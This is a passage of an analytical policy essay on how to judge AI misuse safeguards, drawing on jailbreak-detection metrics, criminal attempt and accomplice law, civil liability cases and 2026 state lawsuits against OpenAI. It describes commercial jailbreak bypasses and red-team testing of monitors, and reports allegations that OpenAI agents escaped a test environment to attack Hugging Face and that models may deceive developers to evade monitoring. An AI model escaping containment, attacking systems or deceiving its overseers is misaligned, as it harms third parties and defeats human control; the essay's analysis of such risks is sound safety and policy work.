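The longer history of terrorism gives a tighter bound, though for a different period. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, says terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of this kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001, with low lethality. Twenty-five years without a highly lethal attack put the upper bound at 3/25 attacks a year, or about one every eight years. However, most of those years came before capable chatbots, so they did not test the present danger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues,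 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

Sceptics have a better argument than the lack of recorded cases. Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a good reason to doubt that many groups will attempt an elaborate biological weapon, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will use chatbots, which are cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. Boko Haram fits both points. It has reportedly adopted AI widely but for conventional weapons, even though some former members said they were open to mass-casualty ones.

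### Signals that come earlier

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so developers and regulators need to count more frequent events that occur earlier on the path to harm.

Counting separate operations that involve serious misuse, and how many return after a ban, would be more informative than counting banned accounts, though bans are the easiest to count. One persistent person with many accounts could look like dozens of attackers, and a developer that banned him dozens of times could look very effective. The Telegram fraudster used 73 access keys, most likely stolen, and Boko Haram's units managed accounts on several platforms.

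The number of detected attempts is useful only with an estimate of how many were missed. The developer could estimate this by having red-teamers imitate attackers without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff catch 30 of 50 imitations, they detect about 60% of attempts. If they also catch 120 real attempts, the true number is probably near 200, provided that real attackers are as easy to catch as red-teamers. Skilled attackers are probably harder to catch, so 200 would be an underestimate.

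The time from a bypass to its detection matters because attackers can do damage until someone notices. The fraudster began using AI in September 2025, and Trend Micro discovered his operation about eight months later, in May 2026. The average detection time will be too low if it leaves out bypasses that nobody has found yet. Developers should also report how many old bypasses they discover each quarter and how long each had been working.

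Bypass techniques that criminals use are a stronger warning than those only researchers have found, because someone has already decided they are worth using. Trim went from a forum post to a commercial product in 82 days, so a developer that took three months to fix the bypasses would have been too late to stop the launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body collect reports of jailbreaks and publish their frequency, severity and time to fix for each model. This would also give companies less control over what is revealed.

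The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that guardrails are the fairest part of a system to judge a model on, partly because capability gain can be observed only after they fail. That is mostly true of gains by real attackers, but trials with unprotected models can estimate possible gains beforehand.

Forecasts can help if they are precise enough to be proved wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Juelich and co-authors for Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the premise that such an attack has happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur. To take an invented example, a prediction that the attackers will use an open-weight model would fail if investigators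 found that they had relied entirely on a closed one. Recording predictions beforehand stops people from claiming afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

Nobody can fully check predictions about the first attack until it happens, but forecasters could make similar predictions about the earlier signals, with dates and probabilities. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that criminals will sell a working bypass of a named model within six months. A common scoring method is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The forecaster would score 0.09 if the bypass went on sale and 0.49 if it didn't. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. After a few dozen such forecasts, a regulator would have some idea whose warnings to take seriously.

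## Attempts and impossibility in criminal law

Under the harm form of the outcome standard, a safeguard can be said to have failed only once someone has suffered an injury or loss. In criminal law, by contrast, a person who shoots at someone and misses has committed a serious crime, even if the intended victim never notices. Courts have also had to decide how to treat people whose attempts could never have worked, such as a thief who reaches into an empty pocket. Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards but gets a useless weapon recipe is in a similar position.

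### Why a failed crime is still a crime

Yaffe (2014), in *Criminal Attempts*, divides most theories of attempt into two groups. On the intent view, the person's state of mind justifies the punishment, since the act itself often does no damage. Supporters have to explain why a free society may punish people for their thoughts, and they usually answer that a firm intention someone has begun to act on is different from an idle wish. On the danger view, punishing thoughts would be monstrous, so something about the act must be wrong. Supporters then have to explain what was wrong with an act that hurt nobody, and they usually point to the risk it created or how close it came to causing harm.

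In *When Is an Attempt to Commit an Impossible Crime a Criminal Act?*, Spjut bases attempt law on danger. He argues that a criminal prohibition usually restricts one person's freedom for the sake of another's security. The law against murder protects people from being killed, and the law against attempted murder also protects them from acts that risk killing them. Spjut assumes that a rule is morally unjustified if it restricts some people without benefiting anyone else, so he concludes that an attempt law must protect people from a risk.

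Yaffe thinks both groups overlook the distinctive feature of attempts, that the person was trying to do something forbidden. He gives the example of a father who tells his daughter that she will get no ice cream if she jumps on the sofa. When the father catches her charging towards it, she objects that he never told her not to *try*. Nobody would accept this excuse, because forbidding an act also forbids trying to do it. Yaffe likewise thinks that if the state may make an act a crime, it may also criminalize trying to commit it. He uses "trying" to mean acting on an intention that commits the person to everything success would involve.

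There are practical reasons to punish attempts too. CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a chapter of a criminal law casebook, quotes a California judge's remark that attempt law would be largely pointless if nobody could use it until the shooter had pulled the trigger. Punishing failed attempts also strengthens deterrence. Suppose one robbery in five succeeds, the police catch every robber, and a completed robbery carries ten years in prison. If courts punished only successes, a robber would face two years on average. If a failed robbery carried five years, the average would be six.

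People who agree that attempts should be crimes still disagree about how severely to punish them. Imagine two people who shoot at their enemies with equal skill and determination, but one misses because the target bends down to tie a shoelace. Weisberg's *The Story of Rizzo* summarises the main positions on such cases. Someone who punishes according to blame would give both the same sentence, because only luck separates them, while someone who punishes according to harm would be more lenient with the one who missed. Deterrence can support either answer. Both shooters expected to succeed, which is a reason to threaten them with the same punishment, but a lighter sentence for failure gives someone who has missed once a reason not to shoot again.

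American states mostly compromise, often setting the penalty for an attempt at about half that for the completed crime. Federal drug law makes no such reduction. CALI includes the case of Roy Mandujano, who received fifteen years after he took $650 from an undercover officer to buy heroin, failed to find any and gave the money back.

### Where preparation ends

Most crimes begin with steps that are legal in themselves, such as buying a map or renting a car. Courts therefore need a rule for when preparation becomes an attempt.

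In January 1927, Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around the Bronx looking for a man they planned to rob of a payroll of about $1,200. They went to the bank and several building sites but never found him, and the police, who had been following them, arrested all four. A jury convicted them of attempted robbery. New York's highest court praised the police but overturned Rizzo's conviction. The court held that an attempt requires acts so close to the crime that, in all reasonable probability, the crime would have happened without timely interference. The men had not met this standard because they had not found anyone to rob.

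Under this test, called dangerous proximity, a person who stops before completing a crime can still be guilty of attempting it. In *People v. Acosta*, which CALI also covers, a New York man ordered cocaine, let the courier into his home, inspected the drugs and sent them away because the quality was poor. The same court held in 1993 that he had attempted to possess cocaine, since the only step left was to accept it.

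The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, treats conduct as an attempt at an earlier stage. A person commits an attempt by taking a "substantial step" towards the crime, if the step strongly confirms the criminal purpose. The Code lists steps that can be enough, including scouting the place, searching for the victim, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. Rizzo and his gang had spent the day searching for their victim, so a jury could probably have convicted them under this rule.

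Weisberg points out that the search for a dividing line mixes several concerns: how near the act was to the crime, how likely the crime was if nobody intervened, and how well the act confirms other evidence of intent. The dangerous proximity test mainly concerns nearness and likelihood, so it suits the danger view, while the substantial step test mainly concerns confirmation of intent.

### Attempts that could never have worked

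The two views differ most clearly when success was impossible from the start. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Moran* recounts an 1890 case in which a police officer saw a man put his hand into a woman's pocket in a crowded market and pull it out empty. She disappeared into the crowd, so nobody could prove there had been anything to steal. New York's highest court still upheld his conviction for attempted larceny. Chief Judge Ruger observed that nobody would deny that many people had attempted to reach the North Pole, though none had succeeded.

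English judges had accepted impossibility as a defence for pickpockets who reached into empty pockets. *Decoding the Impossibility Defense* (Yeager, 2018) traces the first official recognition of the defence to an English ruling of 1864. American courts rejected it in cases like Moran's, which lawyers call cases of factual impossibility. Another standard example is a person who aims at someone and pulls the trigger without knowing that the gun is unloaded.

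The other extreme is a person who tries to break a law that does not exist. Levy, in *It's Not Too Difficult*, imagines someone who sticks out his tongue at strangers, believing this is illegal. Although he means to break the law, he has not attempted any actual crime. This is pure legal impossibility, and it remains a good defence.

The difficult cases lie in between. In *People v Jaffe* (1906), Jaffe bought a roll of cloth that he believed was stolen. An employee had stolen it for him, but the owners had recovered it and, working with the police, used it as bait. The New York Court of Appeals overturned his conviction for attempting to receive stolen property. The majority reasoned that nobody can know goods are stolen when they are not, and that Jaffe had completed the purchase he intended without committing the crime. A failed pickpocket, by contrast, would have committed theft if he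 had succeeded.

This distinction depends on how one describes what Jaffe was trying to do. If he was trying to buy that particular roll of cloth, he succeeded, and the purchase was legal. If he was trying to buy stolen cloth, he failed only because of a fact he did not know, like the pickpocket. The California Supreme Court faced nearly the same facts in 1961, when the police had recovered stolen conduit before the buyers received it, and it rejected the buyers' argument based on Jaffe's case.

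Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code settles most of these disputes. A court takes the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be and asks whether the conduct would then have been a crime or a substantial step towards one. Jaffe and the pickpocket would be guilty. The man with his tongue out would not, because he was mistaken about the law rather than the facts. The drafters justified the rule partly by the defendant's dangerousness, as Levy notes. Someone who does everything he can to commit a crime has shown he is dangerous, even if this particular act was not. Thirty-seven states have explicitly abolished the impossibility defence, according to a count that Yeager quotes.

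Some judges still defend the danger view. In 2001 the Michigan Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent an obscene photograph to a sheriff's deputy he thought was a fourteen-year-old girl. The majority allowed the attempt charge to proceed. Justice Kelly dissented, arguing that the state punishes attempts out of concern that people may cause or nearly cause the harm the law forbids, and that impossibility removes this concern.

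The English courts reversed their position on impossible attempts within about a year. Under a 1981 statute, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime even if the crime is impossible. In *Anderton v Ryan*, decided in May 1985, the House of Lords, then the highest court, heard the case of a woman who had bought a video recorder she believed was stolen. The judges had to assume it was not. A majority acquitted her, reasoning that an innocent purchase could not become a crime merely because of what she believed.

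The House of Lords abandoned that reasoning in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed to receive and distribute drugs smuggled from India. He thought his suitcase contained heroin or cannabis, but it held snuff or some similar harmless plant matter. Lord Bridge, who had written one of the main opinions in the earlier case, now said that it was wrong, because every failed attempt is innocent if one ignores what the person intended. He gave the example of a man who stabs a bolster, a long pillow. Whether the man is attempting murder depends on whether he believes the bolster is his enemy.

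Lord Bridge's argument is a strong objection to sorting acts into innocent and guilty without considering intent. It is less effective against the danger view, because people can compare acts by risk without calling any of them guilty. Firing a loaded gun and missing is riskier than stabbing a pillow, whatever the attacker believes.

Finally, some attempts are so hopeless that punishing them seems absurd, such as trying to kill someone with a magic spell. Spjut found that courts in three American states had suggested in passing that "inherent impossibility" might be a separate category. Yeager compares picking a passer-by's empty pocket with picking the pocket of a shop mannequin. He says that most people feel there is a difference, but that the law has no settled way of explaining it. On the danger view, the difference is that passers-by, unlike mannequins, often carry wallets, so a person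 who makes a habit of reaching into their pockets will eventually take someone's money.

### Proving intent from acts

People who accept the intent view can still worry about how courts determine intent. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Oviedo* (1976), an undercover agent arranged to buy a pound of heroin from Oviedo. The powder passed a field test, but a laboratory found it was procaine, which was not a controlled drug. Oviedo testified that he knew it was not heroin and was trying to cheat the buyer. The jury did not believe him and convicted him of attempting to distribute heroin.

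The appeal judges accepted that Oviedo had believed the powder was heroin but still overturned his conviction. They required that a defendant's acts mark his conduct as criminal "without any reliance on the accompanying mens rea" (guilty state of mind), and that the acts differ from what law-abiding people commonly do. Oviedo had said that the powder was heroin and had hidden more of it inside a television set. The judges thought that, without real heroin, these acts were too consistent with a non-criminal scheme.

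The judges relied on Enker's *Impossibility in Criminal Attempts* (1969), which argues that juries can easily infer a guilty mind from a person's reputation, past convictions or unpopular friends, whereas acts are visible and harder to lie about. Requiring a specific act also limits the power of the police to arrest people they merely dislike. An experiment described by CALI supports the concern about juries. Mock jurors in an attempt case tended to judge a Muslim defendant more harshly than a Christian one, even when the facts suggested that the Muslim defendant was innocent.

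Courts have since separated Oviedo's requirement from the impossibility defence. Under the Sixth Circuit's *Attempts*, model jury instructions with commentary current to May 2026, it is no defence that the drugs were fake, but the government must still show that the defendant's conduct as a whole clearly confirms that he thought they were real.

### A wrong recipe as an impossible attempt

These judges and scholars were not writing about AI, so applying their work to bypasses is an argument by analogy, not a statement of the law. Suppose a man who wants to poison a crowd gets past a model's safeguards and receives a recipe that cannot work. On the intent view, he is as blameworthy as if the recipe were correct, like Shivpuri with his suitcase of snuff, but on the danger view this particular recipe is harmless.

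The comparison overstates the prosecution's case in one respect, because Shivpuri had received the suitcase and gone to hand over a package, while the poisoner has only obtained instructions. Under the test used in Rizzo's case, even a perfect recipe would leave him far from an attempt, because he would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the poison and find a way to use it. Under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor might argue that a weapon recipe counts as material designed for the crime, but would still need strong evidence of the poisoner's purpose.

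Attempt law has moved far towards the intent view, but this does not support the conduct standard for safeguards. The pickpocket's conviction for an impossible crime depends on what he intended, whereas a safeguard has no intentions and its developer normally intends to prevent the crime. A poisoner who gets a wrong recipe is still guilty, which is a good reason to ban his account and perhaps to call the police, but his guilt does not make the safeguard any worse.

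An authorised red-teamer who extracts a working recipe does not intend a crime, so they have not attempted one. If safeguards failed only when the user had criminal intent, the same technique would count as a failure when a criminal used it but not when a tester did. Developers pay testers because a technique that works for a tester would also work for a criminal.

The table separates the judgement of the person from the judgement of the safeguard.

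| Who got past the safeguard, and with what | Did the person intend a crime? | Could the answer help an attacker? | Has the safeguard failed under the conduct standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner, working recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoner, wrong recipe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tester, working recipe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tester, wrong recipe | No | No | Yes |

The conduct standard gives the same verdict in every row, whatever the user intends, so it is not the intent view applied to machines. The capability form of the outcome standard is much closer to the danger view, though it also requires the answer to add to what an attacker could already do.

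The danger view therefore applies to safeguards better than the intent view does, but the result depends on whether one assesses the danger of a single answer or of the technique that produced it. In Yeager's example of the two empty pockets, a capable model that happens to give a wrong recipe is like the passer-by, because its next answer may be right, while a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is like the mannequin. An attacker can keep asking the capable model, so one wrong answer is poor evidence that a bypass is harmless.

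The requirement from Oviedo's case also applies to AI safeguards, because it concerns acts that a court can assess without knowing what the person was thinking. Law-abiding people commonly make many of the requests that models receive, like the earlier one about igniting a firework charge. A developer who tried to guess which users were dangerous would have to rely on the sort of evidence that worried Enker. The clearest tests of a safeguard use requests that almost nobody would make for a good reason, like half of those in FAR.AI's test. If a model answers one, the tester can call it a failure without knowing anything about the person asking.

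### Penalising the gatekeeper

Developers are more like people who carelessly endanger others than people who attempt crimes. Attempt law barely covers carelessness. Weisberg notes that someone whose gross recklessness happens not to kill anyone is not guilty of attempted murder, because he did not mean to kill, but he may be guilty of reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to act recklessly in a way that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt and the offender did not want to hurt anyone.

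By analogy, a developer could be at fault for releasing a poorly protected model even if nobody had misused it yet and the developer didn't want anyone to. This counts against the harm form of the outcome standard. It gives less support to the conduct standard, because endangerment requires at least the possibility of danger. For example, a developer whose safeguards let through only useless answers would have broken its own rules without endangering anybody.

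Inspections of tobacco retailers come closer to the conduct standard. In a test purchase, a young person working with inspectors tries to buy cigarettes. If the shop assistant sells them, the shop has broken the law, even though the inspectors take the packet and nobody smokes it. The Synar Amendment, a 1992 American law, requires states to carry out random, unannounced inspections of this kind. A state risks losing federal grant money if more than 20% of its tobacco retailers sell to underage buyers.

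Waiting for harm would be useless here because smoking-related disease can take decades to appear, and nobody could trace it to a particular packet of cigarettes. The test sale is informative because the shop assistant does not know the buyer is working with inspectors, and so would probably have sold to any other teenager who looked the same age. Similarly, a model that answers a tester's forbidden request would probably answer an attacker who sent the same words, unless the developer's account checks treated the two differently.

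An elaborate bypass is more like a purchase with an excellent forged identity card than an ordinary test purchase. Many places excuse a shopkeeper who took reasonable care and was deceived. A similar allowance for developers would mean judging a safeguard partly by how much effort the bypass took. But this would be harder to justify for weapons than for cigarettes, because a deceived shopkeeper sells one packet, while a single bypass that reaches the wrong person could contribute to many deaths.

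Tobacco inspectors can count sales without testing the tobacco because every packet contains real cigarettes, and legislators settled the question of danger when they banned sales to minors. A model's answers, by contrast, vary, and some are wrong. Before counting bypasses in the same way, a tester would first have to show that the model, without its safeguards, could give working help of the kind the rule forbids. The tester could then reasonably count bypasses without grading every answer, provided that someone checked a sample, since some techniques get past a refusal only by ruining the reply.

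## When the law holds a supplier responsible for helping

Criminal law also punishes people who help others commit crimes. An AI developer is more like such a helper than like the would-be poisoner, because the attacker carries out the attack and the developer at most supplies something useful. The rules on helpers differ on whether the help must have worked, and so do the conduct and outcome standards.

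### Must the help have worked?

If a servant unlocks the back door for a burglar, but the burglar doesn't notice and climbs in through a window, the servant's help makes no difference.

Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*, a person commits an offence if he gives someone who intends a crime the "means or opportunity" for it, believing that he is probably giving aid. His conduct must also be conduct that "in fact aids" the other person to commit a felony. The servant's conduct did not aid a felony, so he is not guilty of this offence. The New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the second degree*, which covers help with the most serious felonies, also requires actual aid.

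The Model Penal Code does not require the help to succeed. A person who acts with the purpose of promoting or facilitating a crime is an accomplice if he aids the criminal or attempts to. The servant would therefore be guilty of the burglary itself. If the burglar never turned up, a separate provision would make the servant guilty of an attempt.

England's *Serious Crime Act 2007* covers acts "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence, whether or not anyone commits it. A servant who unlocks a door for a burglar could therefore be guilty even if the burglar never comes. He would generally face the same maximum sentence as a burglar.

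| Rule | Must the help work? | Must the crime happen? | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, criminal facilitation | Yes | Yes | Belief that one is probably aiding someone who intends a crime |
| Model Penal Code | No | No, but without it the helper is guilty only of an attempt | Purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime |
| Serious Crime Act, section 44 | No, but it must be capable of assisting or encouraging | No | Intent to assist or encourage |
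| Serious Crime Act, section 45 | No, but it must be capable of assisting or encouraging | No | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will assist or encourage it |

Suppose the helper hands over a weapon recipe that cannot work. New York's offence would probably not apply, because the recipe aids nobody. The Model Penal Code would still cover a helper who wanted the attack to happen. The English Act is harder to apply, since a useless recipe cannot assist an attack but might encourage someone to try one.

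None of these texts makes liability depend on whether the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere. In 1894, Alabama's highest court removed a judge named Tally from office over a telegram he had sent to stop anyone from warning a man that armed pursuers were coming to kill him. The court held that Tally had aided the killing if his telegram made it easier, even if the victim would have died anyway. By that reasoning, a model that repeats a freely available recipe could count as helping, even though it adds nothing to what the attacker could already do. The capability form of the outcome standard requires more than the criminal law does in this respect.

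### What the supplier must know or want

Ordinary suppliers seldom commit these offences, mainly because they lack the required state of mind. The Model Penal Code requires a purpose to help the crime, and section 44 of the English Act requires intent. The *Serious Crime Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* add that foreseeing a consequence is not enough to prove intent. A developer that trains its model to refuse weapons requests plainly does not intend to help with them.

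New York's offence and section 45 require only certain beliefs, but a company with many customers will rarely hold them about any one customer. Suppose a million people ask a model about a chemical and one in 10,000 of them is planning a crime. The developer can expect about 100 such users. But New York's offence concerns aid to "a person who intends to commit a crime", and the developer does not believe that any particular user is probably such a person.

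The English Act might reach further. Section 46 covers someone who believes that his act will assist one or more of several offences but does not know which. A prosecutor could argue that releasing a model is a single act, and that its developer is sure some users will commit fraud with it. The developer could answer with section 50, which excuses people who prove that they acted reasonably. Courts consider the seriousness of the expected crime and the person's purpose, so the defence would be easier for the developer of a general writing tool than for the developer of a model that reliably helped people build weapons. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called the Act's offences "tortuous", and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a chatbot.

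Two American conspiracy cases show why the kind of product matters. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the goods were for. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the size of the orders made an innocent explanation implausible. Most chatbot output is more like sugar, but detailed help with a nerve agent would be closer to morphine.

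A company can also learn about one particular customer. If its staff read a customer's conversations, conclude that he is planning an attack and let him continue, the company can no longer say that it couldn't distinguish him from its other customers. A rule that bases responsibility on what a company knows therefore gives companies some reason not to read conversations.

Florida is testing how far existing criminal law extends. In April 2026, the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, accusing it of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University the year before, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties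 for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which suggests that existing offences may not clearly cover this conduct.

### Civil claims for aiding and abetting

In civil cases the burden of proof is lower, but American plaintiffs have still struggled to hold suppliers responsible for their customers' wrongdoing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The group had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies knew this and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the terrorists much like their other users.

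The justices suggested that in other cases a supplier might be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way, or for selling a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. A model that gives expert help with weapons might fit the second description. The plaintiff would still need an injury to sue over, because civil aiding and abetting requires a wrongful act that has hurt someone.

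*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) was another unanimous ruling for the supplier. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over the misuse of their guns, so Mexico argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers who supplied cartels. The court found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and that the makers' failure to control dealers more strictly showed at most indifference. A developer whose only fault was a weak safeguard could make a similar defence.

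In March 2026 the court applied similar reasoning to copyright. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The justices held that knowledge alone does not make a provider liable for its customers' infringement. The provider must have intended its service for that use, either by encouraging infringement or by offering a service tailored to it. The ruling does not directly govern claims about violence or hacking, but it makes a theory based on failing to cut off bad customers look even less promising.

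Courts may find it important that a chatbot composes its answers itself, whereas the internet provider carried other people's files and the platforms hosted other people's posts. A plaintiff could argue that composing an answer is active help. The AI developer would reply that it did not choose that answer and had tried to prevent it.

### Proving that the help made a difference

Plaintiffs who cannot show culpable participation can instead claim negligence or a defective product. Negligence means causing damage by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability concerns the product's condition, and courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect and that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits.

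Both claims require damage, as the harm form of the outcome standard does, but neither requires an intention to help criminals. Both also depend on how good the safeguards were, so a victim could lose a negligence case if the attacker used an ingenious bypass that a careful developer would not have prevented. Bypass tests could be useful evidence. If attacks that often work on one company's model consistently fail on another's, a plaintiff can argue that a safer design was available.

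American courts often reject the defence that someone else's crime, rather than the defendant's carelessness, caused an injury if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that raised this defence after building classifiers to block weapons requests would struggle to call those requests unforeseeable.

The plaintiff also has to prove causation. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's fault, and in a civil case the plaintiff must show that it probably would not have. The share of successful attacks that are due to a model's help is g / (q + g), where *q* is the attacker's chance of success without it. This share is more than half only if

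g > q

On statistics alone, then, the model must more than double the attacker's chance of success. If the model is responsible for only a third of the successful attacks, as in the earlier example, the odds are two to one against any given victim having been hurt because of it, so all the victims could lose their cases. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, which would make it responsible for about 30% of successes. The almost fivefold gain that the UK AI Security Institute found for written protocols would put that share at nearly 80%. Evidence from chat logs of what the attacker did with the answers could change the odds in a particular case.

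The but-for test fails when several suppliers would each have been enough, because, applied strictly, it would excuse all of them. In the earlier example, either of two models, A and B, raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%, so nine in ten successful attacks depend on having at least one of them. But A's developer can say that the attacker would otherwise have used B, and B's developer can say the same about A.

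Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. In similar language, Florida alleges that OpenAI's conduct was "a substantial factor" in the harm.

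The comparison with merging fires works well if the attacker took the same instructions from both models. It works less well if he used only A, because B then contributed nothing to the attack. Still, A did supply the help, and a court that excused A's developer because B was available would also have to excuse B's developer if the attacker had used only B.

Sometimes nobody will know which model supplied the crucial step. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in their companion's direction, and one of them hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters had been careless, and both were in court. That may not be true of two models' suppliers, since the attacker might have downloaded one of the models and retrained it himself.

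The but-for test works again when an attack needs both models. Removing either one lowers the chance of success from 10% to 1%, so each developer is a cause of the same nine in ten successes. A developer could honestly show that its model adds nothing by itself and still be a legal cause of the attack.

### The state suits against OpenAI

At least ten American states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* counts ten claims in its complaint. Four concern deceptive or unfair trade practices, two concern negligence, and two concern product liability. The other two are for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public.

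Florida alleges harms including suicides, violence, addiction among teenagers and cognitive decline. In the university shooting, two people died and six were injured. The state alleges that ChatGPT told the accused gunman when the student union was busiest, how many victims would attract national attention and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his gun.

In the exchanges that Florida describes, the student asked and ChatGPT answered, so they are examples of help without a bypass, the quantity *a* in the formula for expected harm. The capability gain is also uncertain, since he could have found out for himself when the student union was busy. Florida may have a stronger argument that the conversations should have alarmed OpenAI than that any single answer made the attack possible.

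The safeguards that Florida's complaint says are missing would mostly protect children and vulnerable users. The state says that the free version of ChatGPT does not check ages, that parental controls work only if families choose to link their accounts, and that OpenAI tested its product inadequately. In September the attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

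Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

The states suing OpenAI differ in emphasis. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Idaho's list of harms includes deaths, cyberattacks and a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Iowa's attorney general emphasised harm to children and false assurances of safety. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep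 improving them.

These eight suits rely on consumer protection law, so the states' main complaint about safeguards is that OpenAI misled people about them. The states say the company gave the impression that its safety testing was adequate while undermining safety for profit. Nagle (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*, similarly says the states accuse the company of concealing risks to public safety.

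Deception claims come closer to the conduct standard than negligence claims. Under Florida's consumer law, for example, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, and each wilful violation can cost up to $10,000. If a company advertised that its model would never help plan an attack, a tester's successful bypass would be evidence against the advertisement even if no attack followed, though the same bypass would be weaker evidence against a company that had promised less.

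California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents, not misuse by its customers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

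The state complains that during experiments OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it includes in released models. Researchers have good reasons to do this when they test for dangerous skills. The more serious allegation is that OpenAI did so in an environment the agents could leave and without watching them properly.

California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Causation may be simpler here than in Florida, because no human attacker stands between the company's systems and the damage. But a ruling for California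 would give little guidance on when a company is responsible for a user who gets past its safeguards.

### Duties to report before anyone is hurt

A lawsuit over an injury comes too late to prevent it, so lawmakers have also required developers to report some incidents to officials. Whether these rules help with bypasses depends on how they define an incident.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition has four parts:

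- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

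Only the fourth part, which covers deception by the model, can apply before anyone suffers harm. It does not cover a user who talks a model into giving weapons advice. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify as a loss of control under the third part only if it had injured somebody, although the agents' behaviour might meet the fourth.

SB 53 also sets a baseline for comparison. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't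 rely on this exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, so the baseline doesn't shift as rivals release new models.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A bypass could be evidence that a company broke its framework, but only if it contradicts something the company promised there.

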